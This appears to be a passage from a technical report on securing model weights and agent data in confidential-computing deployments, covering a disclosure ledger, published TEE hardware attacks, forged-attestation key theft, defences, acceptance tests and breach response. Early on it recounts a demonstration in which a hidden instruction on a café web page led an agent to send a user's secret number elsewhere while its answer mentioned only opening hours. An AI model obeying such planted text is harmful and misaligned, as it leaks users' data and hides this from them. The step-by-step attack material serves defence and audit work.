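1. The agent prepares a record of the user, the recipient, the exact data and the reason for sending it.
2. A ledger service in a separate TEE adds the record to a log and confirms that it has done so.
3. Only then does the agent send the data. If the ledger does not confirm, nothing leaves.

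The ledger numbers each user's records consecutively and signs the latest number, so a user who downloads the log can detect a missing entry. The client also checks that the inference service writes to the same log that the user reads. Otherwise, the provider could record disclosures in one log and show users another.

In a demonstration, a user gave the agent a secret reference number and told it to keep the number private. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address, and the agent followed it. The agent's answer gave only the opening hours, but the log showed the request containing the number. CORDE gave the user evidence of the leak but did not prevent it.

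The researchers measured the overhead on an NVIDIA H100 running Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Over 723 tasks with frequent calls to outside services, the average time per task rose 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, and a task needed between 18 and 19 records on average. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a record in the log.

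The percentage is low partly because the model was slow. A faster model that made the same calls in 15 seconds would spend about 5% of its time on records. The agent also completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the test provides little evidence about agents that work well. The ledger should be able to support a large service, since it handled 877 records a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

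CORDE relies on vLLM to keep users' data separate and not to open connections of its own, because the researchers' checking tool covers only the part of the system written in the programming language Rust. A provider could hide information inside an innocent-looking record, and the researchers assume it would not risk being caught. If too many ledger servers fail at once, users lose access to their records. Someone also has to read the log, and few users will unless software flags unusual entries for them.

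In the example, the customer can start with outgoing connections blocked and no ledger. If the customer later lets the model search the web, or if the model company wants fault reports from inside the guest, a ledger would let the customer see exactly what data left the guest.

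## Attacks on the hardware and what they mean for the keys

The key broker, the agent policy and the user's own checks all depend on the processor to keep the guest's memory private and to sign only true reports about the guest. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published several attacks in which Intel or AMD server processors failed to do one or both.

Half of the attacks in the table require someone to open the server and plug in an interposer, a device that goes between a memory module and the processor. The others require only control of the host's software. A remote administrator could try only the software attacks, but the customer's administrators in the running example have both physical access and control of the software.

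| Attack | Access and equipment cost | Affected processors | What it exposed | Attestation forged? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Physical, about $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Encrypted memory, which the attacker could corrupt or replay | Probably possible, since it alters protected memory | None planned by AMD |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical, under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A key that signs attestation reports | Yes | None |
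| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel's attestation keys; a signing key inside an AMD guest | Yes, on Intel | None |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Physical, $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | A TDX guest's memory, in the default mode | Yes, on TDX | Probably needs new hardware |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Host software, no equipment | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Control of programs in the guest; a private key | No | Microcode, July 2025 |
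| Fabricked, April 2026 | Host software and BIOS, no equipment | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005, going by AMD's list of fixes | All of a guest's memory, to read and change | Yes | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Mior, November 2026 | Host software and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Tested on one AMD EPYC 9135; Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips possibly affected | A guest's memory, to read and change | Yes | Firmware dated August 2026; platform update planned for December |
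| Skyfall, November 2026 | Host software, no equipment | AMD EPYC | Register contents, including a disk-encryption key | No | Microcode dated August 2026; platform update planned for November |

The customer cannot avoid the physical attacks by choosing a different processor from NVIDIA's supported list. Researchers demonstrated TEE.fail on the generation of Intel processors that includes Emerald Rapids. AMD's Milan uses DDR4 memory, which Battering RAM targets, and DDRop works against DDR5 servers with Intel or AMD processors.

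### What memory encryption leaves out

The physical attacks exploit two weaknesses in how server processors encrypt memory. First, the encryption is deterministic, so the same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer without the key can see when a value repeats and can sometimes recognise it by comparing its ciphertext with that of known values. The nonces in the encrypted weight file prevent this comparison, but to protect memory the same way, a processor would need to store and update a nonce for every small block.

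*TEE.fail* describes Intel's move to weaker memory encryption as a step back from its earlier SGX design for personal computers. Intel made the change to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. A 70-billion-parameter model needs a large server, so it has to run with the weaker encryption.

The processor also cannot tell whether the ciphertext it reads is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone stops a new line from being written, the old one still reads correctly. The page-ownership checks in SEV-SNP and TDX stop the hypervisor from restoring old data, but they do not stop an interposer, which sits outside the processor.

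#### How cheap the attacks have become

Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment for monitoring a server's memory cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the WireTap attack took under 45 minutes and the TEE.fail attack about 15.

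TEE.fail only observed memory, and its equipment had to slow the memory down. DDRop interferes with memory at full speed, and De Meulemeester and colleagues report that an attacker can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. The $159 is the price of parts per set in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. The team has published the board designs and firmware, so a later attacker could skip most of the research.

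According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), two of the attacks, reading another guest's memory and switching that guest into debug mode, work only against TDX's default mode. TDX's optional mode, which adds cryptographic integrity checks, prevents both but does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of a guest they started themselves. A forged measurement is enough to obtain the data key.

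The DDR5 results are so far less severe on AMD's processors. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from an encryption library inside a guest but did not forge AMD's attestation. The processor had ciphertext hiding, an AMD feature that keeps the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. DDRop can interfere with AMD guests, but the attestation reports it forged were for TDX. On DDR4, Battering RAM let attackers corrupt or replay the encrypted memory of AMD guests (The Hacker News, 2025).

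### Attacks through the host's software

StackWarp lets a hostile hypervisor disturb a guest's calculations through a processor core the two share. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used the attack to recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, to log in without a password and to run code in the guest's kernel. The attestation report remains accurate because the guest started with the approved software. In the example, an attacker who controlled the guest's kernel could take the data key or the weights without asking the broker for anything.

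AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10, or "low", on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on another. Zhang and colleagues say the flaw fully breaks the guest's integrity. An AI company that responded only to high severity scores would have ignored an attack that could lead to the theft of its model.

#### The table that AMD's protection depends on

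Fabricked and Mior both corrupt the table SEV-SNP uses to record who owns each page of memory. An AMD server processor has several chips joined by an internal network. The BIOS, the software that starts the server, configures part of that network, even though AMD's security model treats the BIOS as untrusted. If a hostile BIOS misdirects data while the security processor is filling in the table, start-up can finish without an error but with some protections missing.

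Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, used this weakness to read and change a guest's memory and to forge attestation reports, all without physical access. The Mior attack achieves much the same through a separate flaw. *Mior* (2026) calls it software-only, but the attacker must also control a device such as a graphics card, which any GPU server already contains. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the technique for reading and changing a guest's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding turned on.

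*RMPocalypse* (2025) had already described an attack on the same table, and it affected every generation of SEV-SNP processor. Three published attacks on one table in little more than a year suggest that more will follow. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* reports that the network's configuration is spread over dozens of components, too many to test exhaustively, which is another reason to expect more attacks.

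The shorter list of software attacks on Intel is weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks but found them proprietary and undocumented, so they studied AMD instead.

#### Leaks that leave the guest unchanged

The Skyfall attack reads secrets that a guest's processor state leaves in a cache. *SKYFALL* lists guest state, decrypted microcode and protected system memory among the data that privileged software can recover. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine after changing its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They argue that a real attacker could instead step through the guest until the key appeared.

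In the example, the data key passes through the registers while the loader decrypts the weights, which takes about ten seconds on one core. Erasing the key afterwards limits the attacker to that period, but an administrator can restart the pod to create another opportunity.

A hostile host can also learn about a guest's data from the order in which the guest uses memory. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) summarises a study in which researchers traced the memory access patterns of Intel TDX guests. AMD regards such techniques as known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and advises developers to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Encryption libraries often follow this advice, but an inference server that looks up a prompt's words in a table may not, so these techniques probably put users' prompts at more risk than the weights.

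### GPU side channels

Two studies from 2026 looked for similar leaks between tenants sharing GPU servers. Both describe tests between ordinary processes or containers rather than confidential virtual machines, so they do not show whether the leaks persist in confidential GPU mode.

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. They placed two tenants on separate hardware partitions of the GPU. One tenant could identify, with roughly 90% accuracy, which language model the other was running, and could estimate the number of tokens it processed with an average error of 4.6.

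NVIDIA replied that the leak was too coarse to count as a security issue and that untrusted tenants do not share its NVLink connections. Nazaraliyev and colleagues object that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. The dispute matters little for the example, because NVIDIA's reference architecture does not let operators divide a confidential GPU.

Information can leak between tenants even when each has a whole GPU, because the GPUs in a server may share a memory controller on the main processor. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used delays on one GPU to infer the length of a model's answers on another. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. For models that give short refusals, they could also detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

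The method worked only when the model kept sending data to main memory, for example because it did not fit on its GPU. The method also failed on about a third of new runs. A production setup with vLLM, which sent its data in bursts, leaked too little to be useful.

The example's model fits on one B200, so it should not produce the steady traffic that Song and colleagues relied on. However, confidential mode sends data through staging buffers in main memory, and the effect of that traffic would need a separate test. If departments that distrust each other share the server, the customer can put each department's pods on GPUs with separate memory controllers. This separation almost removed the signal in Song and colleagues' study. Neither study recovered weights or the text of prompts.

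### How a forged report releases the data key

An attacker who can forge attestation does not have to break into the model company's guest. With a signing key extracted from an Intel processor, as in TEE.fail, one of the customer's administrators could get the weights as follows:

1. The administrator runs a program on an ordinary computer and has it request the data key.
2. The broker sends a fresh challenge. The program puts the challenge and its own public key into a forged report that lists the approved guest and configuration.
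3. The Attestation Service follows the signature to Intel, finds the firmware up to date and sees that every measurement matches.
4. The release policy allows the request, so the HSM unwraps the data key as the broker instructs.
5. The broker encrypts the data key to the public key in the report. The program decrypts it and then decrypts the 140 GB file, which is already in the customer's storage.

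Even an uncompromised HSM does not protect the weights from a forged attestation report, because it never checks whether the guest is genuine. A cloud key service that verifies attestation itself would accept the forged report too, as would C8s's separate key deposit service. The fresh challenge does not help, because the attacker can sign a new report each time. The request looks like any other pod starting in the HSM's log.

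The HSM still protects the wrapping key, so the attacker cannot decrypt other models' data keys without getting the broker to release each one. This is a good reason to restrict each customer to its own key paths. If the wrapping key were stored in the broker's memory, someone who broke into the broker could take every data key at once.

TEE.fail extracts the signing key, so the attacker can forge attestations on any computer, even after removing the interposer. With DDRop, Fabricked and Mior, the attacker's guest runs on the compromised server, and the genuine processor signs a false measurement of it.

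#### How TEE.fail reached NVIDIA's GPUs

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking an NVIDIA chip. They presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads without any TEE protection. They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, the software that dstack-capsule extends.

Trustee guards against such borrowing by requiring a hash of the GPU's report inside the processor's report, but this safeguard depends on the approved guest. An attacker who forges the processor's report may not be running the approved guest at all, and can include the hash of any GPU report. The broker then receives two valid signatures and a correct hash.

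NVIDIA's signature still proves that a real GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere, but not that the weights will go to it. In the current design, the proof that the GPU and its host belong together comes from the processor's side. A GPU that checked its host independently could make this attack harder.

### Whether physical attacks count

AMD and Intel exclude these physical attacks from the threats they promise to prevent. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gives this as the reason AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for TEE.fail. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel also treats interposers as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no microcode update can change the memory encryption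 in current processors.

The researchers reply that customers buy confidential computing to keep out the operator of the machines, who has physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians who can reach the racks, people who tamper with servers during delivery, and authorities that can compel an operator to open a machine. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs specifically so that they don't have to trust the operator, although the hardware makers assume the operator will guard the building.

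The vendors' documentation did not promise protection against physical attacks, but the researchers are right that this exclusion defeats the purpose of the hardware for some buyers, including the model company in the example. The company can reasonably rely on the hardware against a remote administrator if the servers have current firmware, but not against someone who can be alone with the server for 15 minutes.

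AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could let an attacker run code on the company's security processor. AMD considered the attack outside its threat model but made an exception to its policy and released mitigations. However willing AMD is, it cannot repair deterministic encryption in processors that customers have already bought.

### Which defences help

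#### Guarded sites

A guarded building is the most direct defence against interposers. The customer could place its servers in a third party's data centre where its own staff cannot reach them without an escort. According to Ritual's essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An insider could still install an interposer, but would have to get equipment past those controls and risk leaving traces.

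Deliveries should go straight to the guarded site, where staff should inspect the memory modules before installing them. Guards do not help against a legal order to the data centre's operator, or against software attacks by remote administrators. Because Fabricked and Mior require a hostile BIOS, the operator should control BIOS updates and settings. Attestation would not reveal that someone else had changed the BIOS, because SEV-SNP does not verify it.

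#### Allow-lists of known machines

Every TDX report identifies the processor that produced it, so the broker can refuse any processor not on a list. Without a list, an attacker could satisfy the broker with a key extracted from any up-to-date Intel server, including a server bought second-hand. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing only processors in physically secure places and report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

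An allow-list adds little protection if the listed server is in the customer's own server room, because the customer's administrators can extract the key from that server. It works well with a guarded site. But with an allow-list, Kubernetes can't move the pod to a new server until the model company has approved that server's processors.

Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would let a data centre sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor would give it a new identifier and invalidate earlier endorsements, which would help if the server had previously been somewhere unguarded. The tools were not available when the Ritual employee wrote the essay, so the model company may have to keep its list by hand.

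#### Minimum firmware

Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against software attacks that the manufacturer has fixed. AMD publishes the values that a broker should require. The values for Fabricked are in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), and the others are in its StackWarp notice. All values in the table are hexadecimal.

| AMD processor | Minimum microcode for StackWarp | Minimum SNP firmware for Fabricked |
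|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003, Milan | DE | 1D, plus mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 7003, Milan-X | 47 | 1D, plus mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 9004, Genoa | 56 | 1C |
| EPYC 9004, Genoa-X | 51 | 1C |
| EPYC 9005, Turin | 51 | 5 |

The policy has to check both columns and the exact processor model, because a microcode value that is safe on one model is too old on another. On Milan, a policy that checked only version numbers would miss the extra bit. The version numbers come from the security processor's firmware, which Fabricked misleads but does not replace, so an attacker running an old version should not be able to claim a newer one.

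A fix may become available before or after a flaw is made public. AMD released microcode for StackWarp six months before the researchers published, so customers who updated promptly were already protected. Mior was published in November 2026, and AMD planned to give the platform update in December to server makers, who then have to turn it into a BIOS update for customers to install.

Until that happens, a model company that distrusts the host's administrators has reason to prefer Intel servers at a guarded site, because the known ways to forge TDX reports require physical access to the machine. In the customer's own server room, neither make is safe from a determined administrator. On servers without the new microcode, turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a core, blocks StackWarp but not Fabricked or Mior.

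#### Limits on key releases

The broker can limit how often it releases a data key, but an attacker needs only one release to get the weights. Limits are more useful for detecting an attack. If the customer runs eight pods and none has restarted, a ninth request is a reason to investigate. A careful attacker would stop a real pod and send the forged request in its place, so a normal number of requests is only weak evidence that no attack has occurred.

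The company could also require a person to approve the first key release to each new machine. This would not interrupt ordinary restarts on known servers, and staff could question a request from an unexpected place.

### One model at fifty sites

The risk grows as the model company ships the same weights to more customers. Suppose that each site has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, and that the sites' risks are independent. The 1% is an assumption, not an estimate from the attacks above. With 50 sites, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

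1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%. Over three years it rises to about 78%. To bring the yearly chance for all 50 sites down to 1%, the company would have to reduce the risk at each site to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

Many real sites use the same processors and firmware, so their risks are not independent. If those risks are positively correlated, the chance of at least one leak is lower than 39%, but a single new flaw could expose many sites at once. The number of leaks hardly matters to the model company, because one leaked copy is enough to give away the weights.

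Giving each site a separate data key does not reduce the risk, because each key decrypts the same weights. An HSM at every site would not help either if the HSMs unwrapped the key for a forged request. The essay from Ritual makes the same point about secrets in general, that a secret can leak from every additional operator that holds it.

The company can reduce the risk by sending its most valuable model only to a few guarded sites. Other customers could get a smaller or older model whose loss the company could tolerate, or use the most valuable model over the internet, on servers the company controls. Customers who use the internet service would have to send their prompts off-site and would need the client-side checks to keep them private.

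## Testing, patching and recovering a deployment

A deployment can answer prompts correctly even if its broker releases keys to anyone who asks. Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the approved pod gets its key either way. Before the broker holds the real data key, the model company and the customer should test the deployment with requests that ought to fail.

### Acceptance tests

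NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* starts with a test that should succeed, in which an approved confidential pod attests and receives a test key that protects nothing of value. Without this test, a later refusal could just mean that the broker is broken. The model company should put the test key under the same rules as the real one, and the testers should change one thing at a time.

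NVIDIA's list of tests covers altered images, the GPU's mode and attempts to get inside the guest. It has no replay test and no separate test for old processor firmware, so the table adds both.

| Test | Expected refusal | Where it shows | What a success would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pod requests the key | "Access denied by policy" | Client's output, broker's log | Anyone who can reach the broker may be able to get the key |
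| Altered container image, same initdata | Guest rejects the image | Pod events, runtime log on the host | The agent policy does not restrict images |
| Altered image, initdata edited to allow it | Attestation or key denial naming the changed measurement | Broker's log | The broker does not check the initdata |
| GPU outside confidential mode | Denial naming the GPU's mode | Node status, pod events or verifier's log | The weights could enter GPU memory that the host can read |
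| Outdated processor firmware | Denial naming the firmware version | Verifier's log | Servers with known flaws can get the key |
| Replayed report | Rejection of the old challenge | Verifier's log | Old evidence can hide a later change to the server |
| Shell through `kubectl exec` | Kata agent refuses the command | Command's error message, runtime log | Administrators can read the weights and prompts |
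| Logs read from the host | Kata agent refuses to send output | `kubectl logs`, log files on the host | Administrators can read anything the server prints |

For the ordinary pod, the testers can use `kbs-client`, Trustee's command-line tool. NVIDIA shows the refusal as a `PolicyDeny` warning followed by "request unauthorized". A connection error does not count as a refusal, because the request never reached the policy. The tool always sends made-up evidence, even from inside a TEE, so it does not work for tests that need a real guest. In those tests, the pod should request the key through its Confidential Data Hub.

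For the GPU test, NVIDIA accepts a refusal at launch, during attestation or at key release. The model company should insist on seeing the broker refuse, because a refusal from Kubernetes depends on labels that the customer's administrators can edit. The testers should edit those labels too, so that the pod starts and the test reaches the broker.

Installing old firmware on purpose is awkward, and some hardware does not allow it. The model company can instead set the test key's minimum firmware version above the version the server runs. This shows that the rule works, but someone still has to compare the real minimum with the manufacturer's security notices.

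For the replay test, a test guest saves the evidence from a successful session, and a short script sends it in answer to a new challenge. If the replay succeeds, the company should fix the flaw before going further. It is less urgent than a flaw found by the other tests, because the key would still be encrypted to the old guest's public key.

The person who tries `kubectl exec` should have full rights over the cluster. Otherwise the API server may reject the command for lack of permission, which leaves the agent policy untested. To test the logs, the model company can build a test image that prints a made-up phrase, then have someone search the host's log files for it. Without a known phrase, an empty log might only mean that the program printed nothing. The testers can also copy the guest's memory from the host and search the copy for the same phrase.

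NVIDIA recommends keeping the pod events, the verifier's decisions and the key-release records. The model company should rely most on the records from its own broker, because the customer's administrators could alter anything from the cluster.

These tests detect wrong settings, but known software flaws require patches. A deployment could pass all of the tests and still contain the mount flaw that Kata's developers disclosed in August 2026.

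### Patching in order

A patch usually changes the attestation evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore requires new reference values before any production key release. For a new guest image, the example's two companies would go through four steps:

1. The model company calculates the new measurements and adds them to the broker's list, leaving the old ones in place.
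2. The customer replaces one pod, checks that it gets its key and answers prompts, and then replaces the other seven.
3. The model company confirms in the broker's log that all eight pods have attested with the new measurements.
4. The model company removes the old measurements, cancels any tokens issued under them, and starts an old guest to check that the broker refuses it.

If the customer rolls out the new image before the model company approves it, the new pods cannot get the key. With Kubernetes' default settings, the rollout would stall with six of the eight pods still serving. Updating firmware before it is approved is worse, because the server has to reboot, and all eight pods then request keys at once and are refused. Withdrawing the old measurements too early causes a slower outage, in which running pods continue but any pod that fails cannot restart.

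Skipping the last step leaves a vulnerable version approved. *CVE-2025-58354* (2025) describes a flaw that let a hostile host on Intel TDX make selected input and output operations fail so that the guest skipped its initdata check. The host could then run any workload and attest as an approved one. Kata 3.21.0 fixed this, but if the broker still accepted a 3.20.0 guest, the customer's administrator could start one long after the production pods had moved to a fixed version.

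NVIDIA also tells operators to preserve rollback values. The model company can keep old measurements on file without leaving them approved. It can reasonably accept both versions for a few days after a routine update, but after a security fix, any rollback should go to another version that contains the fix.

If someone is already using the flaw to obtain keys, the model company should instead withdraw the old measurements first and accept that restarted pods will fail until the patched version is ready.

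### Validated versions and patched versions

NVIDIA validates particular combinations of software, which can leave customers without recent fixes. It lists Kata Containers 3.29 for release 1.0.0 of its reference architecture and 3.31.0 in the draft notes for release 1.1.0. Neither Kata version has all the fixes from 2026.

| Flaw | Attack | First fixed version | Kata 3.29, in release 1.0.0 | Kata 3.31.0, in draft 1.1.0 |
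|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24834 | Container against its guest | 3.27.0 | Fixed | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-41326 | Host against guest, by copying files | 3.29.0 | Fixed | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-44210 | Pod's creator against host | 3.31.0 | Vulnerable | Fixed |
| CVE-2026-50540 | Pod's creator against host | 4.0.0 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| CVE-2026-64676 | Host against guest's memory management | 4.0.0 | Vulnerable if the feature is on | Vulnerable if the feature is on |
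| CVE-2026-77176 | Host against guest, through mounts | 4.1.0 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Of the flaws still open in these versions, only the mount flaw could expose a guest's data to a hostile host, so it matters most to the model company. The February flaw, CVE-2026-24834, affected Kata when it ran with a different hypervisor from the one NVIDIA uses, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24834* (2026).

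The two flaws that let a pod's creator attack the host are mainly the customer's problem. CVE-2026-44210 let an attacker inside a guest read or write any file on the host, and the vulnerability database GCVE records a working demonstration. CVE-2026-50540 let an attacker use a pod annotation to point Kata at a malicious configuration file and run programs on the host as root. *Vulnerability in Kata Containers runtimes (both rust and go) (CVE-2026-50540)* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the developers' suggested workaround, an admission webhook that rejects pods with the annotation `io.katacontainers.config_path`. A webhook is suitable here because the customer is protecting its own machines.

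Kata's developers disclosed that flaw on 20 July, but the notice did not reach the oss-security mailing list until 23 August. The project's advisory at first named only the Rust version of the runtime, although the Go version had the same flaw. Operators should watch the project's own advisories as well as mailing lists, and check which runtime they have installed.

#### Whether anyone backported the fixes

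A distributor can backport a fix (add it to an older version), so a version number alone may not show whether a flaw is fixed. Distributors' records show mixed progress on Kata's flaws. SUSE lists the file-copying flaw as resolved. Red Hat's *Bug 2467462* (2026), which tracks the same flaw in Fedora Linux, still had the status "new" in August, three months after it was opened. OSV's *OESA-2026-3405* (2026) records an August security update for the Linux distribution openEuler that addresses the annotation flaw. For Microsoft's Azure Linux, OSV's *CVE-2026-64676 affecting package kata-containers-preview 3.27.0~preview2-1* lists a preview package that still has the memory flaw.

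Customers who follow NVIDIA's procedure do not get these packages, because it installs Kata from the project's own `kata-deploy` package. NVIDIA's notes mention no backported fixes, and OSV lists no fixed 3.x version for the memory flaw. Cloud Native Now's *Rust Rewrite Readies Kata Containers for Agent Sandboxing* reports that the older Go runtime will get security fixes at least until Kata 5.0, but this does not guarantee new 3.x releases.

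Moving to 4.x takes some work. Version 4.0.0 changed the default runtime, and Kata Containers' *4.4.0* announces a new format for the standard guest disks. Guests that use this format need new reference values. Red Hat's platform isn't an easy alternative either, because its *Chapter 4. Technology Previews* describes GPU support tested on the H100, while the example uses B200s.

The model company should ask NVIDIA for a validated release with Kata 4.1.0 or later. NVIDIA considers any Kubernetes stack compatible with its architecture if it produces the same evidence and preserves the same protections, so the two companies could also test a newer version themselves. The broker should release only the test key until they have a fixed version or have shown that their agent policy blocks the mount attack.

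### When the broker or the HSM is unreachable

Pods that are already running keep answering prompts through a broker outage, because the weights are in GPU memory. A pod that restarts during the outage cannot decrypt the weights and should stop with a clear error. NVIDIA calls this failing closed, and its acceptance tests include a deliberate outage to check it.

The risk from a short outage depends on how often pods restart. Suppose each pod restarts unexpectedly once every 30 days, or 720 hours. During a four-hour outage, the expected number of restarts among the customer's eight pods is

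8 × 4 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.04,

so there is about a 4% chance of losing one. If the same broker serves 50 such sites, with 400 pods in total, about two pods would fail to return. The customer should postpone planned restarts until the broker is back.

Some GPU faults also force a restart. NVIDIA's driver has a "ready" setting that tracks whether the GPU has passed attestation. If someone sets it to 0 afterwards, the driver will not load, and NVIDIA states that the only fix is to reset the whole virtual machine. On Kubernetes, that means a new pod and a new key request.

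#### Mass restarts

Each pod needs one key release when it starts, so rebooting a server requires eight releases and restarting 50 sites at once requires 400. Each release takes three exchanges with the broker, one each for the challenge, the evidence and the key. For the 50-site restart, the broker would handle 1,200 exchanges and the HSM would unwrap 400 keys, which would take four seconds at 100 keys a second.

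Checking the evidence will probably take longer, especially if the broker has to call NVIDIA's online service each time. NVIDIA lists the delay from attestation and key release among the benchmarks for a new deployment. The model company should measure this delay with many pods starting together. After each failed start, Kubernetes waits longer before trying again, up to five minutes by default, so some pods may stay down for several minutes after the broker is working again.

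Limits on key releases have to allow for these peaks. If the company permitted only eight releases an hour, a second reboot within the hour would take the whole service down. An alert to staff is safer than an automatic refusal, provided someone responds to it quickly.

#### Redundant brokers

A second broker in another building would keep one failure from blocking restarts, and a second HSM would need a securely transferred copy of the wrapping key. NVIDIA's release doesn't include this part, so the model company has to design it.

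Both brokers must apply the same policy. If one accepts an old guest image that the other rejects, the customer's administrators can block the network path to the stricter broker and get the key from the other. Forgetting to update the backup broker could therefore undo the last step of a patch. The model company should install the policy and reference values on both brokers from one signed source, and run the must-fail tests against each broker.

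Staff may also want an emergency mode that skips attestation when the verifier is down, or a spare copy of the data key at the customer's site. Either would give an attacker a reason to cause an outage. A customer that cannot tolerate downtime should pay for more brokers instead.

### Responding to a suspected breach

Suppose the broker's log shows an unexplained ninth key release for the customer's eight pods. The model company does not yet know whether this is an attack or a fault, but it should act as if the key has leaked:

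1. Stop releases of that customer's key at every broker. NVIDIA advises recording who stopped them, why, what the decision affects and who must approve the recovery.
2. Copy the audit records to storage that the suspected people cannot change. These include the attestation evidence, the broker's decisions, the HSM's log and the cluster's events.
3. Decide whether to shut down the running pods. Stopping key releases does not affect them, and if the attacker is inside a guest, every extra hour exposes more prompts.
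4. Find the cause and fix it.
5. Rotate the keys, repeat the acceptance tests, and only then resume releases.

Investigators should save the records before anyone deletes a pod. They will have less evidence than in an ordinary investigation because they, like the host's administrators, cannot read the guest's memory, and the agent policy stops them from opening a shell. The broker's records may be the only evidence the customer's administrators could not have edited.

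The company must fix the cause of a key compromise before rotating the key, because the same attack could otherwise obtain the new one. If someone has extracted an attestation key from a processor, the company must remove that processor from its list of approved machines. If the attacker used an old guest image, the company must withdraw that image's measurements.

If a data key leaks, the model company has to generate a new one, encrypt the weights again and send the customer a new 140 GB file, because replacing the wrapping key alone doesn't help. It should also replace the broker's credentials, the HSM's PINs and any other secrets the guest held. If the attacker might have the pods' private keys, those need replacing too, and the customer should treat earlier prompts as exposed.

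Rotating the data key does not protect weights that someone has already copied. An attacker with the decrypted weights needs no key. An attacker with the old key can decrypt the old encrypted file, and asking the customer to delete that file does not help if there is another copy. The new key protects future versions of the model. For the stolen version, the company's remaining options are mostly legal, though it may also release a better model sooner to make the stolen one less valuable.

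### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should ask for evidence that the audited party could not have made up alone. NVIDIA's deployment checklist lists an owner for each item, so the auditor can see whom to ask. The model provider, for example, keeps the measurements and key IDs, while the server's manufacturer and the platform operator keep the firmware versions.

Some evidence is harder to collect in production. NVIDIA's configuration template calls for reading the GPU driver's version by running `nvidia-smi` inside a guest, but the example's agent policy blocks that command. The auditor can run it in a test pod with the same guest image and compare that pod's measurements with those of the production pods.

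| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who can approve a measurement or change the release policy? | Signed change history with the approvers' names, and the HSM's joint-approval settings |
| Does the approved software match the code that someone reviewed? | An independent build that produces the same digest |
| Which versions are running, and do they have known flaws? | The broker's attestation results, compared with current security advisories |
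| Does the broker refuse what it should? | Dated results of every failed request, for each broker, with the policy version |
| Has the company withdrawn old versions? | The date of removal and a later refusal of the old guest image |
| Does every key release match a pod start? | Broker, HSM and cluster logs, matched by time and request ID |
| Can administrators read prompts in the logs? | A search of the host's and monitoring system's logs for a test phrase |
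| What happens when the broker fails? | Results of a planned outage, including the error from a restarted pod |
| Can staff stop key releases quickly? | A timed rehearsal, with the record of who approved the recovery |
| Who has had physical access to the servers? | Building access logs, delivery records and hardware inspections |
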